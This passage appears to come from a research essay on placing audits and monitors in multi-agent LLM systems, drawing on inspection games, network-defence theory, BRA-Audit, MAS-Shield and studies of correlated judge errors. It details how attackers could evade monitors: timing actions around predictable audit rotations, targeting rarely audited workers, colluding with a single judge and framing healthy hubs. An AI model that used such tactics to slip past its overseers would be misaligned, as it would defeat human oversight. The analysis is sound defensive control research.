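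But the best plan for a single round is not the best plan against a patient attacker. With two audits, it never checks a worker at all, so it has the same flaw as the fixed list. With three audits, it checks workers too seldom. If an attacker stays in an agent until the first audit, the expected number of harmful rounds is $(1-p_i)/p_i$ and the expected total harm is

$$h_i\,\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

This comes to 2.2 for the orchestrator, 2.5 for a lead and 16.2 for a worker. A patient attacker would choose a worker, the least harmful type of agent in the system, because it can keep doing a little damage for a long time.

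The operator can instead make these totals equal by auditing the orchestrator with probability 0.58, each lead with probability 0.45 and each worker with probability 0.22. The total harm is then 7.2 whichever agent the attacker targets, but the expected harm from a single quick attack on the orchestrator rises from 1.78 to 4.2. An operator can use the one-round plan if it wipes the agents' memories after every job, but should move audits towards the workers if the agents keep their memories.

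Melvin Dresher devised an *inspection game* in which an inspector has a small number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and a potential violator can watch them happen. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a more general version in which the violator can break the rules several times, with a different reward each time. The motivating case is a state that diverts nuclear material bit by bit until it has enough for a bomb.

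If the violator can see inspections, it can act without risk once the inspector has used the last one. Suppose there are three periods, one inspection and at most one violation, and the violator loses as much by being caught as it gains from a successful violation. Under von Stengel's formula, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/4. If the inspection is still unused, the inspector uses it in the second period with probability 1/3, and otherwise in the third with certainty. The overall probabilities of inspection in the three periods are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The inspector tends to wait because an early inspection leaves the later periods unprotected.

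The same applies to an operator whose budget covers a whole job instead of a single round. If the agents can tell when an audit has taken place, the operator should save some audits for the end.

Two of von Stengel's results are encouraging for auditors. The best inspection probabilities depend only on how many periods and inspections remain, so the inspector does not need to know whether a violation has already gone undetected. If the inspector can commit to the random schedule in advance, the violator's best response is to behave legally while inspections remain.

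### When it pays to protect the centre

In each of these games, attacking an agent does a fixed amount of harm, and an audit protects only the agent audited. If bad content spreads, auditing a hub can also stop content that started elsewhere. Suppose an audit of a lead catches everything wrong in its workers' reports. With three fixed audits, of the orchestrator and the leads, an attacker is left with only the harm a worker can do directly, such as deleting a file. If that is half of the worker's total, the fixed list leaves a harm of 1 instead of 2, which is less than the 1.78 that the random plan left when each audit covered one agent.

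Economists have studied a more general contest, in which someone also gets to design the network. In *Attack, Defence, and Contagion in Networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014), a designer chooses the links and places units of defence on the nodes. An adversary then places units of attack, which capture undefended nodes at once and spread through them until they meet a defended one. If $a$ units of attack meet $d$ units of defence, the attack wins with probability

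$$\frac{a^\gamma}{a^\gamma + d^\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how much an advantage in numbers counts. The losing units disappear and the winning units carry on.

The main theorem shows that a star with all the defence at its centre is the best design, or very nearly the best, for large connected networks whose value grows faster than their size. *Conflict and Networks* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier, 2015), a survey by the same researchers and a colleague, explains why by comparing one hub with two.

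Suppose a network has 12 nodes, the attacker and defender have four units each, and the network's value is the square of the number of surviving nodes that remain connected. In a star, the attacker captures four outer nodes, and the four units then attack the hub with even odds. If the hub holds, eight nodes survive, so the expected value is half of 64, or 32. If the network instead has two linked hubs with two units defending each, the attacker can send two units against each hub. Both hubs hold in a quarter of cases, for a value of 64. In half the cases one hub falls and the winning units attack the other, which holds half the time and saves four nodes, worth 16. The expected value is only 20.

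The survey contrasts this with Albert and colleagues' conclusion that networks with hubs are vulnerable to deliberate attack. The two results are compatible because Albert and colleagues removed undefended hubs, whereas a hub is an asset when the designer can concentrate enough defence on it.

More checks on the same agent are the closest audit equivalent to more units of defence. If one audit of the orchestrator misses some attacks, several different audits could raise the odds of catching them, and the theorem supports concentrating audits on the orchestrator. In the ten-agent game, extra audits of the same agent add nothing because the game assumes that a single audit is perfect. In the theorem, outer nodes also count only for their contribution to the size of the network, which suits workers that only supply text better than workers with permission to spend money.

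Whether to build a protected centre also depends on cost. The survey describes a model in which protection is perfect, attacks don't spread and the designer only needs the network to stay connected. If the attacker can remove any two of ten nodes, an undefended network needs 15 links, with three at each node. A star needs nine links and a protected hub, so it is cheaper whenever protecting one node costs less than six links.

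Most operators have to defend a system that already exists. Dziubiński and Goyal (2014), in *How to Defend a Network*, take the network as given and ask which nodes to protect when the attacker removes unprotected ones. The important sets of nodes are *separators*, whose removal splits the network into more pieces. The defender needs to protect at least one node in each separator that is worth attacking. Dziubiński and Goyal find that these are typically not the nodes with the highest centrality scores.

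In the ten-agent tree, the orchestrator and each lead are separators on their own, so blocking all of them requires protecting three agents. Auditing the most central agents first would protect the same three in this tree.

Even in a star, protecting the hub is not always worthwhile. Dziubiński and Goyal work through a star of four nodes whose value is again the square of the number of connected survivors. If protecting a node costs 3.5, the best defence changes with the attacker's cost per node:

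| Attacker's cost per node | Nodes worth protecting |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1 | All four |
| 1 to 5 | None |
| 5 to 13 | The hub |
| Above 13 | None |

When attacks are easy, an attacker facing a protected hub attacks the outer nodes instead, leaving the hub with no network to connect. Protecting only the hub is worthwhile when the outer nodes are hard enough to attack that most attacks on them are deterred. Worker agents that read web pages and emails are easy to attack, which is a reason to doubt that hub-first auditing is enough for them.

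The survey also discusses networks in which each node's owner decides whether to pay for its protection. Protecting one node diverts the attacker to others, so owners can protect too much as well as too little. In a star network where protecting only the hub would be best for everyone, the only stable outcomes are that all the owners protect their nodes or none do. If different companies own the agents in a system, each company's audits may push attacks onto its partners.

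### An audit rule with a memory

BRA-Audit is closer to these ideas than a fixed centrality list, because it takes into account when an agent last had an audit. Wang and colleagues score each output by multiplying two numbers:

- the number of rounds since the last audit of the agent that produced it
- its reach, meaning the number of outputs it could affect, including itself

This product is called exposure. An audit covers everything that led to the chosen output, back to the previous audited points. The system places audits one at a time, each where it removes the most exposure from all the later outputs. In the final round, it always audits the agent that produces the final result and counts that audit towards the budget.

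The chain of six agents from the previous section shows why the compulsory final check matters. If all six agents are equally overdue, auditing each one would remove the following exposure.

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Exposure removed | 30 | 44 | 45 | 36 | 20 | 0 |

The exposures of agents 1 to 3 add up to 15, and three later agents would otherwise inherit them, so agent 3 scores 15 × 3 = 45. Agent 6 scores zero because no agent comes after it, so without the compulsory check the rule would never select it, even though it answers the user. With a budget of 40 percent, the system audits agents 6 and 3, which together cover the whole chain. Selecting by MAS-Shield score led to audits of agents 3 and 4, which left the last two agents uncovered.

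Wang and colleagues compared their placement with random placement at the same 40 percent budget. BRA-Audit scored 0.860 on logic questions, compared with 0.820 for random placement, and 0.902 compared with 0.821 on a task in which agents develop research ideas. Token use differed by no more than about 3 percent between the two. These are useful gains, although random placement alone recovered most of the performance lost to the attack.

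They also tested the rule on coordination tasks, such as choosing a leader, with each part of the exposure score removed in turn. The full rule scored 0.821, compared with 0.793 without reach and 0.758 without the time since the last audit. Ignoring an agent's position lowered the score less than ignoring how long it had gone unchecked. One likely reason is that, without the time term, the rule keeps choosing the same points until the graph changes, so it acts as a fixed list.

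Small differences in these tests call for some caution, because in one of the three network types, a team under attack with BRA-Audit scored 0.846, higher than the 0.803 scored by the same kind of team with no attack. The 6.3-point loss from dropping the time term is therefore more convincing than the 2.8-point loss from dropping reach.

BRA-Audit rotates its audits, but anyone who knows the graph and the audit history can predict the rotation. Suppose the six-agent chain runs one job after another and keeps its audit records. Agent 6 gets an audit in every job, and the other audit goes to agents 3, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 4 in the first six jobs. An attacker could work out this sequence in advance and act just after an agent's audit, when that agent's exposure score has dropped.

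How much the attacker gains depends on what the auditor reads. In the chain, the final audit covers everything since the previous audited point, so the auditor may still find a bad message sent in between. The attacker does better with an action that takes effect immediately, or with a message in the longest stretch between two audits, where the auditor has the most to read. In a branching system, the attacker could also use a branch that leads to no audited output in that round.

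The experiments do not measure this risk, because Wang and colleagues chose the malicious agents in advance and these agents did not adapt their position or timing to the audits. A harder test would give the attacker the rule and the audit history, let it choose which agents to corrupt after the system had placed its audits, and run the same attacker against random placement. BRA-Audit's lead of four to eight points could then shrink or reverse, because the attacker cannot calculate where random audits will fall.

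An operator could also combine the two approaches by drawing audit points at random, with higher odds where the exposure score is higher. This would do somewhat worse against ordinary errors, as the random plans did in the ten-agent example, but no agent would be certain to go unaudited in any round.

### Keeping the work graph secret

An operator might prefer to keep the fixed list and hide the work graph so that an attacker can't calculate which agents are central. Secrecy helps against an attacker who has to guess. Against the fixed list of three audits, an attacker who picks an agent at random causes an expected harm of 1.4, compared with 2 for one who knows the list.

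But this protection disappears if the attacker learns the graph. *WebWeaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who controls a single agent can infer the links of the whole system. An attacker may not even need the links. Many systems have an orchestrator, a few leads and some workers, and knowing only that is enough to predict which agents a hub-first auditor will check.

Blocki and colleagues argue in their 2013 paper that audits, like encryption, should remain secure when everyone knows the method. The random plans meet this standard. The figures of 2.31 and 1.78 are for an attacker who knows the work graph, the harm values and every audit probability.

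The operator still has to hide the result of each draw until an attacker can no longer act on it. BRA-Audit selects its audit points before a round begins, and a randomised system might do the same. If the agents can read the file that holds the selection, an attacker who controls one of them can learn what will be audited, just as with a fixed list.

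## Redundancy in the audit graph

Random audits with a hidden draw make it hard for an attacker to predict which agents will be audited, but the attacker can also target the auditor. A single model that checks every agent is the hub of the audit graph. It is highly exposed because it reads text from every agent, and any of that text could contain instructions meant for it.

Wang and colleagues tested this in their work on MAS-Shield by giving six-agent teams a single judge that colluded with the malicious agent. The table shows accuracy on commonsense questions, alongside results from an earlier trial in which the single auditor was apparently honest.

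| Layout | Attack, no defence | Attack, honest auditor | Attack, colluding judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 67.86% | 81.76% | 51.54% |
| Star | 68.73% | 84.62% | 59.84% |
| Tree | 65.27% | 79.76% | 49.42% |
| Complete graph | 68.79% | 82.38% | 56.23% |
| Cycle | 65.44% | 78.33% | 49.75% |

In every layout, the team was less accurate with the colluding judge than with no defence, by 9 points in the star and 16 in the chain. A judge that approved everything would have left accuracy unchanged. This one probably lowered it because it also rejected correct answers.

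When Wang and colleagues instead corrupted auditors at random, at an average rate of one in six, the single judge scored between 82.8 and 85.6 percent. A lone auditor therefore withstands random corruption but fails under a targeted attack, much like the hubs in the 2000 experiment. The size of the difference is uncertain. If the judge in the chain had scored 81.76 percent when honest and 51.54 percent when corrupt, random corruption should have produced about 77 percent, but the reported figure is 83.13. The tests must have differed in some other way.

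### Counting independent auditors

The *redundancy* of an agent's audits is the number of independent auditors that check the agent. If a single objection is enough to stop an output, an attacker has to corrupt all of these auditors to keep the system from catching the agent's bad outputs.

Redundancy also helps when honest auditors make mistakes. Suppose each auditor catches 60 percent of compromises, and the operator of the ten-agent system always audits the orchestrator and both leads. The orchestrator's auditor will miss a compromise 40 percent of the time, so the expected harm from attacking the orchestrator is 10 × 0.4 = 4. The expected harm is 2.4 from attacking a lead and 2 from attacking an unaudited worker.

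A second independent auditor at the orchestrator would miss 40 percent of what the first one missed. The expected harm there would fall to 10 × 0.16 = 1.6, and the attacker's best targets would become the leads, at 2.4 each. Adding a second auditor for each lead would lower that figure to 0.96. The workers would then be the best targets, at 2 each, and further audits of the three central agents would not reduce the expected harm from an informed attacker.

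If the second auditor misses exactly the same compromises as the first, the orchestrator's expected harm stays at 4. Most real pairs of auditors fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share $m$ of compromises, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

With $m = 0.4$, this is $0.16 + 0.24\rho$, so the second auditor brings the worst case down to 2.4 only if $\rho$ is at most 1/3.

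### How often models make the same mistakes

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If auditors' misses were as correlated as these errors, a second auditor would lower the orchestrator's expected harm from 4 to 2.9, compared with 1.6 if the misses were independent.

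For a larger panel, we can calculate how many independent judges would give an equally reliable average. With $n$ judges and an average error correlation of $\rho$, that number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For these three models it is 1.4. However many judges the panel has, the number can't exceed $1/\rho$, which is 1.8 here.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with nine somewhat older models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time.

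Many of Kohli's items were ambiguous, and a model that sided with a large minority of people counted as wrong. But ambiguity can't explain all of the correlation, because Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8.

It is not clear how much an operator gains by using models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found almost no benefit from using different companies. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

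Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight model lowered the correlation to 0.07. The small models were much less accurate, at 66 percent, and a mixed panel of 11 scored slightly lower by majority vote than the three leading models alone (91.5 percent against 93.3). But when one auditor's objection is enough, independence can matter more than accuracy. If the orchestrator's second auditor catches only 40 percent of compromises but has a correlation of 0.07 with the first, the expected harm falls to 2.6, compared with 2.9 for a second auditor that catches 60 percent with a correlation of 0.56.

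The voting rule also affects how many of a panel's correct answers the operator can use. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5 percent, and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Acting on any objection would preserve a lone correct one that a majority vote discards, but the operator would also act on every mistaken objection.

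All these measurements come from fixed sets of questions, and none tests whether auditors catch compromised agents. An attacker who can try many versions of a message would look for one that every auditor misses, so auditors' errors could be more correlated under attack than in any of these measurements.

Auditors can also fail together because they read the same material. In the earlier example, two models that read only lead B's report would both miss worker B2's deletion of the backup, even if different companies made them. A program that checks the file system would catch it.

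Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes judges share. An operator could do this by planting 100 known compromises and recording which ones each auditor misses. If two auditors each miss 40 and their errors are independent, both will miss about 16 of the same compromises. If both miss the same 35, the second auditor catches only 5 of the 40 that the first missed.

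### Random committees and the one-third bound

If the same three auditors always check the orchestrator, an attacker who corrupts those three can get anything past them. MAS-Shield instead draws three small models at random for each output it checks. The output passes if all three approve it, and a single objection sends it to a vote of the full panel of larger models. To avoid the vote, the attacker needs a committee made up entirely of corrupt auditors. If $f$ of $n$ auditors are corrupt and the committee has $m$ members, the chance of this is

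$$\binom{f}{m} \Big/ \binom{n}{m}$$

With 12 auditors, 3 of them corrupt, there are 220 possible committees of three, and only one is entirely corrupt.

If each audited output has a 1 in 220 chance of drawing an entirely corrupt committee, the chance of drawing at least one such committee over 100 outputs is 37 percent. An attacker that can see the draw before acting can wait for that committee, so the system should draw the auditors only after the agent has committed to its output.

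The calculation also assumes that honest auditors always object to a bad output. If each honest auditor independently misses 40 percent of bad outputs, a committee of three honest auditors approves a bad output 6.4 percent of the time. If 3 of the 12 auditors are corrupt, a random committee of three approves a bad output 15.7 percent of the time. Mistakes by honest auditors are therefore a much bigger problem than the rare committee with no honest member.

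For the full vote, Wang and colleagues assume that fewer than a third of the auditors are corrupt. This limit comes from research on *Byzantine fault tolerance*, the ability of a group of computers to agree even when some of them may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different recipients.

Suppose up to $f$ of $n$ auditors are corrupt. Corrupt auditors may never vote, so the group has to be able to decide after receiving $n-f$ votes. But the missing votes might all belong to honest auditors whose messages are late. In that case, $f$ of the votes received are corrupt and only $n-2f$ are honest. The honest votes outnumber the corrupt ones only if $n-2f > f$, or $n > 3f$, so fewer than a third of the auditors can be corrupt. A group of twelve can therefore tolerate three corrupt auditors, but not four.

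If a trusted program reliably collects every vote, an honest majority is enough. But that program is then another single point of failure.

Neither limit guarantees a correct verdict, because honest auditors can be wrong. With 3 corrupt auditors among 12, a bad output wins the full vote if at least four of the nine honest auditors also approve it. If each honest auditor independently approves 40 percent of bad outputs, this happens 52 percent of the time. The chance falls to 9 percent if each approves 20 percent, and to under 1 percent if each approves 10 percent.

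The MAS-Shield experiments are weak evidence about committees under attack. They used six auditors, and the one-third limit allows only one of them to be corrupt, so a committee of three could never be entirely corrupt. Wang and colleagues also give the same accuracy figures for MAS-Shield on commonsense questions in three comparisons: ordinary mixed attacks, the colluding judge and random corruption of auditors. This makes it unclear whether the committee ever faced an attack as targeted as the one against the single judge.

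Some designs try to cope with a corrupt majority. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) weights each agent's answer by its past record. Every agent starts with the same score. After each question, an agent's score rises if the team's answer was good and falls if it was bad, in proportion to the agent's contribution. In teams of five with three adversaries, this raised one model's accuracy on maths problems from 65 to 75.5 percent.

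An operator could weight auditors in the same way, but this would only move the single point of failure. The method relies on a coordinating model, which Ebrahimi and colleagues assume is trustworthy, and on one outside model that grades the answers. An attacker could also behave well until its score was high before misbehaving.

### The cost in false alarms

Each added auditor is one more that could wrongly flag a healthy agent. In runs without an attack, MAS-Shield's committee of three small models had a false alarm rate of 10.9 to 12.7 percent, depending on the layout. Adding the full vote cut this to between 1.9 and 3.1 percent.

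The chain's false alarm rate is 11.6 percent. If the three models' false alarms are independent, each model raises one about 4 percent of the time, and a committee of six would raise one 22 percent of the time. Independent auditors catch more compromises than correlated ones, but they also raise more false alarms, because they are wrong about different outputs.

Auditing more outputs has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues found that BRA-Audit's false alarms, measured in runs without malicious agents, rose even faster on research ideas than on the logic questions mentioned earlier:

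| Share of outputs audited | Logic questions | Research ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 4.67% | 6% |
| 100% | 12% | 16% |

More audits saved some work during attacks, because the system found faults sooner and had less to redo. On the logic questions, going from auditing 20 percent of outputs to auditing all of them cut the tokens used for redoing work from 2,840 to 940 per question. But the tokens used for audits rose from 740 to 5,570, so the saving offset only about 39 percent of the increase.

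When attacks are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs involve a compromise. Three independent auditors that each catch 60 percent would together flag about 9 of those. At the chain's false-alarm rate of 11.6 percent, they would also flag about 115 healthy jobs. The two-stage rate of 2.6 percent would reduce that to about 26, still nearly three false alarms for every real one, even if the full vote never overruled a correct alarm.

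### Isolating a healthy hub

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. If it triggers another check, the alarm causes a short delay. If it isolates the agent, the harm depends on the agent's position. Isolating worker B3 by mistake removes one worker, while isolating lead A also cuts off its four workers, so half of the ten agents stop contributing, just as they would if an attacker deleted lead A.

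Hub-first auditing makes wrongful isolation of an important agent more likely, because the agents whose isolation would disrupt the system most get the most audits. If each audit of lead A had a 2.6 percent chance of a false alarm, and every alarm led to isolation, there would be a 41 percent chance of wrongly isolating lead A at least once in 20 rounds. At the single-stage false-alarm rate of 11.6 percent, the chance would be 91 percent.

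An attacker could also cause the isolation on purpose. A corrupted worker might send lead A suspicious text that lead A then quotes in a report, or a corrupt auditor could simply object. How easy this is depends on how many objections it takes to block an agent. The table compares three rules for a committee of three independent auditors that each catch 60 percent of compromises and wrongly flag 4 percent of healthy outputs.

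| Objections needed to block | Compromises missed | False alarms | Corrupt auditors needed to hide a compromise | Corrupt auditors needed to block a healthy agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 6.4% | 11.5% | 3 | 1 |
| Two | 35.2% | 0.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Three | 78.4% | Under 0.01% | 1 | 3 |

The last two columns always add up to one more than the number of auditors, so a rule that makes compromises harder to hide also makes healthy agents easier to frame. Only adding auditors can make both hiding and framing harder. MAS-Shield avoids part of the problem by letting one objection start a full vote but allowing only the full vote to block an output.

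*BlindGuard* describes a case in which isolating a healthy hub helped. An outer agent in a star had been attacked, but the detector flagged the hub instead, and the system cut the hub's outgoing links. The outer agents had no links to one another, so the wrong answer reached the hub and went no further.

The mistake did little harm because the agents were all answering the same multiple-choice question, about where an aristocratic fox hunter might live, and each could answer it alone. BlindGuard can also take the final answer from a vote of all the agents, so it did not need the central agent to combine their work. In the ten-agent example, however, cutting the orchestrator's outgoing links would stop the job.

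The same limitation applies to BlindGuard's test on runs without attacks, where accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the undefended system in every layout. This result is good evidence that pruning links does little harm when agents duplicate one another's work, but it doesn't show what would happen if each agent had a different part of the job.

### Spare agents and spare links

Backup agents and extra auditors solve different problems. A second auditor for lead A makes it less likely that bad content gets through, but the four workers still lose their lead if A is isolated. A backup lead does not help detect a corrupted lead. It makes isolation less disruptive because it can take over the workers, so an operator can justify isolating lead A on weaker evidence.

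A backup helps only if the attack that corrupted the original can't reach it. A spare orchestrator that loads the same memory will load any malicious instructions stored there too.

Extra links are another kind of spare capacity. Adding seven links to the ten-agent system, for a total of 16, would let every worker report to either lead, so isolating lead A would cut off no workers. But a corrupted lead could then send altered instructions to all seven workers instead of three or four.

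Network scientists have looked for ways to withstand attacks on hubs without adding links. Schneider, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *Mitigation of Malicious Attacks on Networks*, simulated an attacker who removes the best-connected node, recalculates the degrees and repeats. They measured robustness by averaging the size of the largest cluster over the whole attack:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{Q=1}^{N} s(Q)$$

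Here $N$ is the number of nodes and $s(Q)$ is the share of all nodes in the largest cluster after $Q$ removals. $R$ ranges from about $1/N$ for a star to about 0.5 for a complete graph. Unlike the percolation threshold, $R$ includes damage that occurs before the network collapses.

They then picked two links at random and swapped their endpoints, which left every node's degree unchanged, and kept the swap only if $R$ increased. On maps of the European power grid and of Internet service providers, they also required that the total link length not increase. Changing about 5 percent of the links raised $R$ by 45 percent on the power grid and 55 percent on the Internet map, while the percolation threshold hardly changed.

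The method produced a structure called an "onion" when it was applied to simulated networks with no limit on the number of changes. The best-connected nodes form a core, surrounded by rings of nodes with progressively lower degree. Nodes with the same degree can usually reach one another without going through a better-connected node, so the outer rings stay connected when the core is attacked.

This method is of little use for a small hierarchy. The ten-agent system has just enough links to stay connected. Under the attack that Schneider and colleagues simulated, its $R$ is 0.13, and no rewiring that keeps the system connected and every degree unchanged can raise it above 0.14. The method also treats links as interchangeable, but a worker can't take instructions from another worker just because that link would make the graph more robust.

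Even in a larger network, an onion structure is designed to stay connected when nodes are removed. The paths that connect its outer rings without the hubs would also let bad content bypass an audited hub. Zeng and Liu (2012), in *Enhancing network robustness for malicious attacks*, point out that a network that withstands the loss of nodes does not necessarily withstand the loss of links, and that the best structure for withstanding link loss looks entirely different from an onion. This matters for defences that block individual channels between agents instead of removing whole agents.

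### Auditors that depend on the agents they audit

Adding auditors gives less protection if they depend on the system they are checking. For example, an auditor may read logs that a worker stores or receive its material through the orchestrator. The agents may also depend on the auditors, if the system holds back every output until an auditor approves it.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied what happens when two networks depend on each other. Their example is a power grid and a communication network whose computers control the power stations and run on electricity from those stations.

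The model pairs each node in one network with a node in the other. A node works only if it belongs to the giant component of its own network and its partner works. When some nodes in the first network fail, their partners in the second fail too. These failures cut off other nodes in the second network from its giant component, so those nodes also fail and take down their partners in the first. The cascade continues until no more nodes fail or none are left.

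For two random graphs with the same mean degree $\langle k \rangle$, the system survives only if the share of nodes left after the initial failure is at least

$$\frac{2.4554}{\langle k \rangle}$$

At a mean degree of 4, the pair collapses after 39 percent of the nodes fail at random, compared with 75 percent for a single random graph.

The collapse is also sudden. Just before the threshold, about 31 percent of the nodes still work, and just beyond it almost none do. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) contrasts this collapse with the gradual breakdown of isolated networks. An operator would get little warning from counting the working nodes.

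In this model, hubs no longer protect against random failure. A wide spread of degrees makes both interdependent networks more fragile, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, which is easily cut off. For a given mean degree, a network with bigger hubs also has more of these poorly connected nodes.

The thresholds don't apply to ten agents and a few auditors, but the same kind of cascade can happen at that scale. Suppose worker A1 keeps the logs that lead B's auditor reads, and the system blocks any output that no auditor has checked. A false alarm isolates lead A, which cuts off worker A1. Lead B's auditor then has no logs to read and can't approve lead B's reports, so the system blocks those too and both branches stop.

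Removing the dependence is safer than letting unaudited outputs through when an auditor fails. Letting them through would keep lead B working, but an attacker could then stop the audits of lead B by disabling worker A1, the least harmful kind of agent in the system. The operator can remove the dependence by giving auditors their own copy of the logs, recorded by software that no agent can change and delivered without passing through the agents they check.
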